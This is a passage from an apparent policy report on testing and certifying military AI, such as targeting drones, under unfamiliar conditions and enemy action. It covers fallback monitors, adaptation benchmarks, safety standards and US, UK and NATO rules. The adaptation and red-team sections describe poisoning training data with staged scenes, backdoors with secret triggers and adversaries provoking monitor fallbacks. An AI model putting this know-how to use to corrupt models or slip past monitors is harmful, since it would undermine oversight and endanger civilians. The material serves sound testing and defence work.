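| A clear view | Suggesting targets from camera images | Send radar images and map the area |
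| Satellite positioning | Reporting exact coordinates | Film, and navigate by landmarks |
| Its link to the operator | Anything that needs confirmation | Record images and fly to an agreed meeting point |
| The link and a clear view | Searching for vehicles | Return home |

Each reduced mode needs its own tests. Sofia and colleagues also point out that some systems, particularly crewed aircraft, must not lose any essential functions.

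An enemy can also trigger a fallback on purpose. With the detector described above, people take over 6.7 per cent of missions when haze is rare. If the enemy uses smoke generators on 30 per cent of missions, the share rises to

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 30.5%.

A unit with enough analysts for one mission in ten would be overwhelmed, even if the smoke caused no wrong labels. If the fallback is to return home, the enemy can protect a convoy just by making the drone's pictures look strange. The enemy can also exploit a predictable fallback by waiting along the route home if jammed drones always take the same one.

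Making the detector less sensitive would counter this tactic but let more real errors through. A better answer is a fallback that disrupts the mission less, such as switching to radar and continuing. Developers can also vary the return routes, and commanders can treat a sudden cluster of fallbacks as evidence of an attack. None of these measures removes the conflict completely, because an enemy can exploit any signal that makes a drone more cautious.

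Handing control to a person also relies on a link that may fail when it is most needed. An enemy who makes smoke may well jam the radio too. Suppose the link works on 95 per cent of normal missions but only 30 per cent of hazy ones. If the drone carries on by itself whenever it can't reach anyone, the software's error rate is about 1.5 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent with a perfect link, and most of the detector's benefit is lost. If the drone abandons the mission instead, the error rate stays at 1.0 per cent, but the drone abandons about 1.5 per cent of all missions and nearly two-thirds of the hazy ones.

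Sofia and colleagues conclude that autonomous systems must be able to abort a mission on their own when communications are poor, while people keep authority over lethal force. For an armed drone, the natural fallback is therefore to hold fire, even though soldiers counting on its support will then have to manage without it.

### Adapting between missions and during them

Engineers can adapt a system between missions by retraining it, as Maven's suppliers reportedly did overnight. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the X-62A's developers retrained the AI every day, updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the new version the next morning. They changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. They could do this because they had good data from each flight and safety pilots on board for the next one, but a unit at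 the front might have neither.

Adapting during a mission is harder, because a system has to notice a change and find a new way to do its job from very little experience. DARPA studied this from 2019 to 2023 in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, AI that excels at chess and Go adapts poorly to an enemy's surprises, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

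*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reviews the programme. Ten teams designed agents and six others tested them. DARPA kept the two groups apart, which earlier experiments had often failed to do, so that the designers couldn't prepare for the surprises. The surprises fell into eight types, which the paper illustrates with chess. For example, the board might gain extra columns, rooks and bishops might swap places, or all the pieces might move forward one square every three turns.

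An agent first played a series of normal games. At a point it didn't know in advance, the testers changed something and measured how quickly it noticed and how well it recovered. They compared it with a strong agent that had no means of adapting. One score divided the adaptive agent's performance after the change by the ordinary agent's performance before it. Another measured the adaptive agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change:

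reaction = A_after / B_before

improvement = A_after / (A_after + B_after),

where A is the adaptive agent and B the ordinary one. If B won 80 per cent of games before the change and 30 per cent after it, while A won 60 per cent after it, the reaction score is 0.75 and the improvement score 0.67. An improvement score of 0.5 would mean that the ability to adapt had brought no advantage.

Agents made progress, but people were still better at some tasks. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presented an agent for Monopoly, one of the test games, that revised its policy as the game developed instead of committing to a complete plan. The agent did best on most measures in an independent evaluation. *NovPhy* (2023) changed the physics in a simulator based on Angry Birds, a game in which players knock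 down structures with a slingshot. Adaptive agents did not reach human performance within the same number of attempts.

The programme also produced a military test. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes simulated battles in which testers could introduce something new and see how attack-planning software coped with it. Simulation lets testers repeat a surprise many times, but they can only use surprises that the simulator's designers can represent.

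The SAIL-ON programme found that recovery did not depend directly on accurately detecting the change. Some agents with no means of adapting did well because their approach did not rely on whatever had changed. A vehicle recogniser that ignores the background, for example, would not need to detect a new background. The programme also found that systems that only interpret images are at a disadvantage compared with systems that can act. An agent in a game can try a move and see what happens, but a recognition model gets no such feedback, so somebody has to identify its wrong labels. A drone can fly round a vehicle for a second look, but this may still not reveal who is driving it.

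More recently, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested language model agents that complete computing tasks by typing commands. They recorded how a strong model solved each task, then changed something its solution depended on. For example, they might make the folder where the agent would normally save its work read-only. The goal stayed the same, the task remained solvable, and nobody told the agent about the change.

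Seven models' average success rate on one set of 140 tasks fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent after conditions changed. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 per cent. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted, so a buyer who compared only those scores could choose the worse model for a changing environment. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 against 92.7 per cent) but much lower after the changes (61.9 against 74.7 per cent).

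When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered about 72 per cent of the lost performance on average. This suggests that a short warning from someone who has already met the new condition could be very valuable to a military user. Agents that noticed the change on their own did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker models more often repeated what had just failed.

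This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON, where the ability to describe a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it, but the two studies measured different things. SAIL-ON's agents had to place a change in a general category, such as "relations" or "events", while Singh and colleagues looked at whether an agent had found the specific cause of its failure. An agent can work around a read-only folder without knowing what type of novelty it is. Stronger models may also simply be better at both diagnosis and recovery, in which case finding the cause may not itself have produced the better results.

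Training on changed environments helped a small open model, Qwen3-8B, complete changed tasks that it had not seen before. When Singh and colleagues trained it on 8,000 ordinary tasks, it completed 11.1 per cent of these changed tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, it completed 29.5 per cent and did no worse on ordinary tasks. When the model also learned to state the purpose of each step, such as inspecting or diagnosing, it completed 37.9 per cent. But on a harder set of tasks, training on altered versions raised success only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

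These scores do not measure how often ordinary changes defeat an agent, because Singh and colleagues chose changes that would break the usual solution. They also made one change at a time, and no opponent responded to the agent's attempts to recover. DARPA has since invited proposals for groups of AI agents that coordinate without central control and remain effective when conditions change, but this is a research goal and does not show that such groups can already do so.

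### The dilemma of adaptation

A system that adapts is no longer the one its testers approved, and this problem grows the longer a weapon stays in service. Sofia and colleagues note that armed forces buy platforms to last decades but need to update software in days, so a system certified in 2025 may have to carry models trained on data from 2040. They propose incremental certification, in which reviewers re-examine only the arguments an update affects, but retraining a model can affect nearly all of them.

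One common side effect is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model abruptly loses earlier abilities when it learns something new. A drone that learns to recognise tanks in snow might get worse at recognising them in summer, and nobody would notice until the season changed. Holder and colleagues mention two remedies. Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, or restrict how much the new training alters the parts of the model that matter most for earlier tasks.

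If each drone learns separately, testers have a different model to examine for each one. Lohn observes that differences among human operators make them less likely to all fail in the same way, but also make it impractical to test each one in depth. The same would be true of a hundred drones that had each learned from different missions. If the drones share what they learn, testers again have one model to examine, but anything one drone learns wrongly spreads to all of them.

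An enemy can cause a system to learn false lessons. Suppose a drone learns that vehicles parked beside a hospital tent are civilian because they have never fired at anyone. The enemy can park lorries beside tents for several weeks and then replace the lorries with rocket launchers. Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect if a model trains on its own confident labels. If the Air Force's targeting model had done this, it would have trained on about three wrong labels for every right one and become more confident in them.

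Developers can let a system adapt to new conditions through bounded updates, which limit how much its behaviour can change. They keep a reference set of images with known answers, covering all the conditions in which the system has to work, and reject any update that changes too many of the labels the system gives those images. The limit has to apply to the total change since the last full test. Otherwise, 30 updates that each change 1 per cent of the labels could change up to 30 per cent in total, and an enemy could bring about that change in small steps. Developers also have to keep the reference set out of the enemy's reach. Even then, the test cannot detect a change that affects only images unlike those in the set, such as a backdoor with a secret trigger. A tight limit may also prevent the system from learning enough to cope with the new conditions.

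A camera or a unit can also attach a digital signature to each image, which shows where the image came from and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an intruder from adding false pictures to the training data. It would not help against the lorries beside the tents, because a correctly signed picture can show a scene that the enemy has staged. Sofia and colleagues describe continuously checking where software components come from as an unsolved problem in defence, and field data are likely to be at least as hard to track.

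Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. To make this possible, developers have to keep the tested versions and a record of which version produced each decision. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend versioned policies and logs that reveal tampering. But somebody first has to notice that the new version is worse, which may take weeks if its errors look like ordinary ones. The old version may also do badly in the conditions that prompted the update, and an enemy who knows its weaknesses has a reason to provoke a rollback.

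Developers can also prevent some parts of the system from learning. Guardrails, for example, doesn't depend on how the pilot or AI chooses its commands, so developers could retrain an AI pilot without changing the monitor that the testers approved. On the drone, a fixed monitor could keep a badly trained model from flying or firing outside the permitted area. Inside that area, it could not stop the model from confusing rocket launchers with lorries.

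## What can testing show about conditions that were not tested?

A perfect test score does not prove that a system never fails. If the drone's software mislabels a share p of vehicles, the chance that it labels n independent test images without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which a perfect score would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

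If the software makes no errors on n test images, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 images without an error, that limit is 1 per cent. To show that the error rate is below 0.01 per cent, or one vehicle in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 images without an error. If the software gets one image wrong, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 images.

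The images also have to be independent. An hour of video of one car park contains more than 100,000 frames, but they show the same few vehicles on the same asphalt, so they count as far fewer independent trials.

The limit also holds only if each condition appears as often in the test as it will in use. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 test images, or 2 per cent, show haze. If the software labels all 600 correctly, the limit on its error rate in haze is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. If an enemy then creates haze on every mission, only this limit still applies, and it is fifty times the limit for the whole test. If none of the images shows snow, the test sets no limit for snow, and any conclusion about snow depends on an assumption about how it resembles the conditions that were tested.

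### Failure rates in safety standards

Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment sort functions into levels, and each level corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. In aviation, the strictest level allows about one failure in a billion hours and the least strict about one in a thousand. Lohn lists missile launch and the identification of friendly aircraft at the two strictest levels, and weapons targeting at lower ones.

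Image recognition falls far short of even the least strict level. Software that processes ten images a second handles 36 million in 1,000 hours. Lohn calculates that to fail only once in that time, it would have to be right about 99.999997 per cent of the time. The best image classifiers in 2020 labelled just under 90 per cent of images correctly on the first guess. By the rule of three, testers would need about 108 million images without an error, or 3,000 hours of flight, to demonstrate the required rate. The car industry's standard starts at one failure in a million hours, which would take a single vehicle running nonstop more than 340 years to demonstrate.

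The comparison is harsh, because one wrong label in a video need not make the whole system fail, and software can compare several frames before it reports a tank. Some standards also do not put a number on software failures. Lohn quotes the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which describes the probability of a software function failing as "difficult at best" to determine. Lohn therefore offers the rates only as a rough guide to the size of the problem.

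Lohn argues that, despite these figures, engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Under the car standard, for example, two independent components that each meet the second-lowest level can share a function that requires the highest level. Engineers can also let a person intervene, or restrict where the system operates, as when a company runs its driverless cars only in dry, sunny places.

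Changing conditions can undermine this approach because they affect several parts at once. Suppose two detectors each miss one tank in 1,000 in clear air, and the system fails only when both miss. If their errors are independent, it fails once in a million times. In haze, each misses one tank in ten, and haze affects 2 per cent of images. The system's failure rate is then

0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0002,

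or about one in 5,000. Testers who tried the system only on clear days would have expected it to be 200 times as reliable.

Lohn also proposes a new kind of standard that would set the required performance for each degree of unfamiliarity. Certifiers would estimate how often a system will meet conditions that are slightly, somewhat or very different from its training data, and decide how well it has to perform in each. For the drone, the requirements might look like this:

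| Conditions | Expected share of images | Highest permitted error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| Clearly unfamiliar | 2.5% | 15% | 0.38% |
| Very unfamiliar | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |

The total is about 1.9 per cent. A commander could learn more from the separate rows, which show that the software may do no better than chance in very unfamiliar conditions. If an enemy raises the share of those conditions from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the total rises to about 6.5 per cent, even though the software still meets every requirement.

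The proposal also needs a way to measure unfamiliarity. Differences in a radar's viewing angle are easy to measure, but there is no obvious way to measure how much gravel differs from grass. People also judge such differences badly, as the results for "glass blur" and darkening showed. Lohn accepts that certifiers may have to rely on rough categories instead of exact measurements.

### The Pentagon's guidebook

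The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test systems while companies are still developing them. It treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, because testers cannot safely interpolate between tested conditions. Aircraft testers measure performance at selected speeds and heights and assume that the aircraft behaves similarly in between. This usually works because performance changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a recognition model will fail, and its failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions.

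Interpolation is more reliable for some conditions than for others. Testers who have tested a model in light and heavy haze can make a reasonable guess about how it will perform in moderate haze, but results from a desert are a poor guide to how it will perform over a town.

The Department of Defense wants testers to use more closely spaced test points and a wider range of conditions than they would for a conventional system. They should also measure average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods. Before testing the model, they should check whether its data cover the places and missions for which the military will use it. If the test images are too similar to the training images, a good score is little evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions. If they are too different, the model may fail for reasons the testers can't identify.

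Testers should also check what the developers were paid to achieve. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose makers earn a bonus for catching every attack. They will tend to build one that scores well on the measure in the contract but raises too many false alarms to be usable.

Under the same advice, testers should also find out whether soldiers know the system's limits, and should test with typical soldiers instead of engineers or hand-picked crews. Such a test might have shown before 2003 that Patriot crews did not know how often the software misclassified aircraft.

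If a system has a run-time monitor, testers also have to show that the monitor detects in time when the model is unreliable, that control passes smoothly to the fallback and back again, and that the fallback can do the job. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue, attention and reaction time.

The Department of Defense expects performance to drift after a system enters service, as its surroundings or its software change. It advises testers to decide beforehand how far performance may fall before somebody intervenes. After a deliberate change to the model, testers may have to check the data, the model and the whole system again, including its worst-case behaviour. Programmes therefore need to keep test teams and equipment that they would normally give up once a weapon is in service.

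The guidebook covers attacks less completely. It tells testers to check for poisoned data and to try adversarial examples, but leaves the cyber risks particular to AI to a separate guidebook, which had not been published as of February 2025. It also postpones a fuller treatment of generative AI, which includes language models. A year later, American forces were reportedly using a language model in the campaign against Iran.

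Testers may also lack the access they need. Standard contract wording on "data" may not cover the training data, and the wording on "software" may not cover the trained model. In some systems, government testers cannot give the model an input they choose and see its output. They can test only the complete product, which makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from the model, the camera or something else. Many of the measures the guidebook recommends are also still being researched.

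### What the National Academies found

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) had examined the US Air Force two years earlier and found more basic problems. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, so each project made up its own. The study recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing across the service, because only its most senior leaders had the authority to make the necessary changes.

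The Air Force traditionally tests an aircraft in two stages. Developmental tests check whether it meets its technical specifications, and operational tests check whether ordinary units can carry out missions with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies found that the two stages are not clearly separate for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after it enters service. A new version may need developmental tests while units are still using the old one.

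The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same study, says that models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. (DAF stands for Department of the Air Force.) One company working on Project Maven had cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, using test images that it withheld from the developers. But such tools measured only how accurate a model was by itself, not how it would perform in a complete system with a particular camera, radio link and crew.

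The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing had not yet published formal guidance on AI when the committee studied it. The office used red teams for cyber-attacks but had none that specialised in AI, and one of its officials asked the committee, "How much testing is enough?" The 2025 guidebook fills part of this gap but is about developmental testing, and the Pentagon cut the operational test office's staff that same year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says it "is not well postured yet" to test AI and other software that needs continuous updates.

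### Stress tests and combinations of conditions

In a stress test, testers deliberately expose a system to conditions beyond those it was trained on, such as added noise, bad weather or unfamiliar objects. The National Academies compare this with testing how much a piece of hardware can withstand. Testers should continue until the system fails, because a model that works at four levels of noise can fail at the fifth or sixth, as the experiment with handwritten digits showed. They can then give users a more precise operating envelope.

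Stress tests often change one condition at a time, but conditions in war occur together. Suppose testers want to vary four conditions with three values each: the light, the ground, the air and how well a vehicle is hidden. There are 81 possible combinations. Nine tests are enough to include every pair of values at least once:

| Test | Light | Ground | Air | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Grass | Clear | In the open |
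| 2 | Day | Gravel | Haze | Half hidden |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Rain | Under a net |
| 4 | Dusk | Grass | Haze | Under a net |
| 5 | Dusk | Gravel | Rain | In the open |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Clear | Half hidden |
| 7 | Night | Grass | Rain | Half hidden |
| 8 | Night | Gravel | Clear | Under a net |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Haze | In the open |

This plan would reveal a model that always fails on snow in haze. It could miss one that fails only when snow, haze and a net occur together, because no test includes all three. Covering every set of three values takes 27 tests. Each test also needs enough images, since 300 images without an error show only that the error rate for that combination is below 1 per cent.

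Testers can find gaps in the training data by comparing the combinations of values it contains with those expected in use. If 54 pairs of values are likely to occur in use and 12 of them appear in no training image, 22 per cent of the expected pairs are new to the model. Researchers call this proportion "set difference combinatorial coverage". The missing pairs show where the model is likely to need more tests, but not whether it will fail there.

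These methods work only for conditions that somebody thought to list. If nobody listed roof type, every drone test in the table might take place over villages with the same roofs. The Department of Defense also warns that covering combinations of conditions may not be enough, because a model can fail under conditions that fall between those in the test plan.

### Controls for shortcuts

Testers can use controls to find a shortcut without collecting data on new terrain. Hiding the vehicles, as in the radar study, shows whether a network could learn the labels from the background alone. But a trained model may not use every clue in its training data, so testers should also put the same vehicle on different backgrounds and see whether the model's label changes.

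Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answer responds to a change as it should, even when testers do not know the correct answer. For example, a model that labels an object a tank should still do so when testers change the background to grass, and a language model's assessment of a report should stay the same when a synonym replaces one of the words. The method is useful in war because testers can apply it to new images before anyone has established what they show. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will also pass.

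### Searching for failures

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If an error affects one input in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A red team can search more efficiently by using each result to choose the next input. It might start with an image that the model labels correctly, alter it slightly, keep the alteration if the model's confidence in the right answer falls, and repeat until the label changes. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of test for finding worst-case behaviour.

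A search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur, because the team chose the inputs for their difficulty. For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply if the search finds nothing, and a different team might have found a failure by starting from another image or trying another trick. The National Academies found that most research on attacks assumes unrestricted access to the model and uses standard image collections, which do not represent military attacks well. Defences trained against known attacks failed against new ones, so a red team that only repeats published attacks will give too favourable a result.

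Backdoors are the hardest case, since testers cannot try every possible trigger. The National Academies suggest instead simulating a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and checking whether the run-time monitor detects the failure. This could show that the monitor detects a sudden drop in performance, but probably not whether it would detect a single wrong label on a particular vehicle.

### Simulation

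Simulation lets testers add snow to any town and repeat an attack thousands of times without endangering anyone. Developers of driverless cars use it to test rare situations and new conditions their cars have met on the road. The National Academies suggest that the Air Force could use digital twins, detailed computer copies of real systems, to test updates quickly.

A simulation can omit details that matter to an AI model. A flight simulator can train a pilot without realistic gravel, but a recognition model may depend on the gravel. The Department of Defense therefore warns in a guidebook that a simulator approved for conventional systems will probably need new approval for AI. It also reports that the Pentagon's chief AI office judged simulations not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

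Testers can compare a simulation with a smaller number of real trials. Suppose the simulation predicts an error rate of 2 per cent in snow, and the software then mislabels 4 of 100 real vehicles in snow. Even if the simulation were right, four or more errors would occur in about 14 per cent of such trials, so the result is only weak evidence that the simulation is wrong. Nine or more errors would occur in fewer than one in a thousand, and the testers could then conclude that the simulation is wrong. Running a million more simulated images would give a more exact error rate for simulated snow but would not show how closely simulated snow resembles real snow.

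### Safety testers and security testers

The Pentagon partly separates testing for accidents from testing for attacks. *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) summarises a workshop at which Jane Pinelis, then at the Pentagon's chief AI office, described how the office tested models. It used natural changes to test "robustness" and hostile ones to test "resilience". The separation makes sense because imitating bad weather takes different skills from imitating an enemy. The Pentagon also planned separate guidebooks for AI, autonomous systems and cyber security, although an armed drone might need all three.

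Trouble arises if nobody tests natural and hostile changes together. Suppose the drone's software has these error rates:

| | Summer | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | 2% | 5% |
| Vehicle with a printed pattern | 6% | 40% |

The safety team tests ordinary vehicles in summer and in snow, and the security team tests the pattern in summer. If they add the two effects together, they will expect an error rate of 9 per cent for patterned vehicles in snow, but the actual rate is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic, because the models in the study of 706 attack-resistant networks became easier to attack when their data changed.

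The safety and security teams also need each other's results. A red team can warn that an enemy could exploit the system's weakness in haze only if the safety team has told it about that weakness. And if the security team asks for adversarial training after the safety team has finished its tests, the approved safety results will apply to an older version of the model.

The National Academies favour closer cooperation between red teams and testers, who would check each system against the threats that the red teams discover. Their term "AI corruption" covers both deliberate and accidental interference, so its causes can include a break-in at a computer centre as well as fog. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires tests in realistic conditions that include possible enemy action. It would be hard to estimate how many more failures joint testing would catch, because the National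 Academies found that even the effect of attacks on people working with AI was poorly understood. At a minimum, the two teams could exchange their lists of failures and both test the final version of the model.

### Testing after a system enters service

Pinelis argued for many small tests in different settings instead of one large test at the end of development. Pinelis said that nobody can test for everything, so test organisations must be more willing to accept risk, and that much of the learning has to happen after a system enters service. The National Academies describe this learning as a cycle in which a unit records the conditions where a model performs badly, developers retrain the model on the new data, and testers check it in both old and new conditions.

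Some driverless cars record data whenever the software disagrees with the driver, which helps developers find useful examples among millions of ordinary ones. A drone could do the same when its operator rejects a label. But commercial tools for this work are designed for a fast, constant data connection, which units at the front often lack. The National Academies suggest that such units may need computers and trained staff to retrain and test models themselves. At the workshop, another official, Chad Bieber, described plans for a "suitcase" test kit that would let people test AI where they use it.

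Even good monitoring takes time to detect a change. Suppose a unit checks 100 of the drone's labels each day and raises an alarm if at least five are wrong. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the unit will get a false alarm about one day in 20. If new conditions raise the rate to 6 per cent, the unit has a 72 per cent chance of noticing on the first day. A higher alarm threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

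This delay strengthens the main objection to continuous testing, which is that it leaves users to discover the failures. If the drone labels 2,000 vehicles a day, a rise in its error rate from 2 to 6 per cent may add 80 wrong labels before anyone reacts. That could be acceptable for a map that analysts will check later, but not for a list of targets. Jacob Martinez of the Air Force's 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron told the workshop that the end user ultimately assumes the risk. But the people most at risk may be civilians who have not agreed to take part in a test, such as a farmer whose lorry the drone mistakes for a military truck.

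The objection is strongest when a force uses monitoring to replace tests it could have run beforehand, such as a simulated date-line crossing for the F-22. It is weaker for conditions that nobody could have reproduced, such as an enemy's new camouflage. The system will encounter these conditions whether or not anyone monitors it, and without monitoring, failures may last longer.

For systems whose output can lead to lethal force, the National Academies want an operational test before any substantive update enters service, rather than leaving users to find every failure. This could be a short test in simulation, and later versions will usually need less testing than earlier ones. The Department of Defense also suggests releasing a system in stages, with limited functions or to a small group of users. Developers could go further and run a new model alongside the old one, comparing their labels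 without anyone acting on the new ones. However, this would not show how operators respond to the new labels.

Frequent testing also creates a statistical problem. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developers submit 20 such versions, each tested on different images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Project Maven's faster evaluations make it easier for developers to correct a model, but also to keep submitting versions until one passes. If the testers use the same images every time, developers can also learn from the scores which changes suit those images, even without seeing the images. Testers therefore need new images and a stricter standard for repeated attempts. A unit facing its first winter in a new country may have too few images of snow for both training and testing, because testers cannot check a model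 with images that developers have used to improve it.

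## Who decides that a system is safe and secure enough, and by what rules?

A test can show that the drone's software mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles, but not whether 2 per cent is acceptable. People have to decide that, and official rules determine who decides, what evidence they need and when changed conditions require them to decide again.

### American rules on weapons and safety

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before units receive it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are among the three both times.

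Much of the directive concerns changed conditions and attack. The Department of Defense requires tests against realistic enemy action. It also requires that a weapon stop or ask its operator what to do if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. Before a weapon enters service, officials must confirm that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data and use, and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

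The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Officials need "sufficient confidence" that they have minimised failures, and they need stronger proof when a mistake could do more harm. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until these thresholds exist, two reviews could accept very different error rates without breaking the rules.

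Several kinds of system do not need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify, although Patriot's automatic mode contributed to the loss of a friendly aircraft in 2003. Developers must still test exempt weapons. Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon under the directive, so a system such as Maven does not need the review, however much it influences a strike.

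The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Such a need is likely to arise just after conditions have changed, for example when an enemy introduces a new kind of drone. Old test results are also least reliable then. Congress has since adopted a provision on these waivers, according to the legal research institute LawAI.

These rules are from the 2023 version of the directive. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order also requires a yearly review. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

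For the engineering, the directive refers developers to MIL-STD-882E, under which a hazard's severity and probability together determine who may accept the risk. For a hazard that could kill someone, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Chance of the accident during one system's life | Risk level | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or more | High | The armed service's top acquisition official |
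| 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Below 0.0001% | Medium | The manager of the programme |

Suppose each drone has a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a fatal accident during its life, which the standard rates as a serious risk. If the drones move to a region with frequent haze and an accident becomes ten times as likely, the chance rises to 0.5 per cent and the rating becomes high. A more senior official should then decide whether to keep flying them. The standard tells programmes to keep tracking hazards as missions, users and software change, but the decision reaches that official only if somebody notices the haze and recalculates the risk. Smoke from an enemy generator is harder to fit into the risk table, because a probability based on past weather does not describe an opponent's choices.

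The standard also bases the amount of software testing on how much control the software has. Software that can cause a fatal accident with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most thorough analysis. Software that only informs an operator's decision needs less, because the operator is supposed to catch its mistakes. Automation bias undermines this assumption. If staff accept nearly every recommendation, the software effectively makes the decisions, but it has only had the testing required for software that informs them.

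### Britain, NATO and China

British policy addresses new conditions more directly. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI, and in November 2024 it turned them into instructions for its staff in a directive, JSP 936. The reliability principle requires a system to be secure and its performance limits to be reviewed regularly, particularly when it learns or enters a new context. British safety rules also require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for flying the drone over summer exercise grounds would therefore not cover flying it over a town in winter.

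Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a senior officer who answers for responsible AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on these officers' work, and the ministry's summary calls it "the start of a journey". A named officer gives critics someone to hold responsible, but that officer still needs testers and the authority to stop a project.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability and "governability". Reliability means that an AI system has well-defined uses and that its owners test its safety and security within those uses. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The Pentagon's principles are almost the same. Testing covers only the defined uses, so outside them safety depends on somebody noticing the problem and acting in time. NATO leaves each member to apply the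 principles itself.

China has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but its defence experts have written openly about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2017 to 2022 for a 2024 study. The experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust, and much the same worries appear in the American literature. However, the articles are several years old and do not show what the Chinese armed forces require before they field a system. The shared worries might make both governments more cautious, but each could also conclude that the other's AI is worth attacking.

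### The American turn to speed

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent operational test office from 94 people to 46, saying this would remove duplication and save money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which set the 30-day goal for fielding new models, also created a Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into law. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy rather than a law, so the board may be able to waive parts of it.

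In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered faster adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It also made "assurance" one of four main aims and required AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness covers performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is broader than the 2023 directive, which asks testers to confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements". Taken literally, the new definition would require evidence about conditions the designers did not plan for, which is the hardest kind to get.

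The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command's approved mission, as published, is to help build cheap unmanned systems quickly and adapt them in use, and it does not mention testing.

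The government argues that delay is dangerous too. In a January speech, Hegseth said that in military AI, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The war in Ukraine gives this argument some support. Russian jamming made Excalibur shells nearly useless within weeks, so a year-long approval process could certify a weapon against tactics the enemy had already changed.

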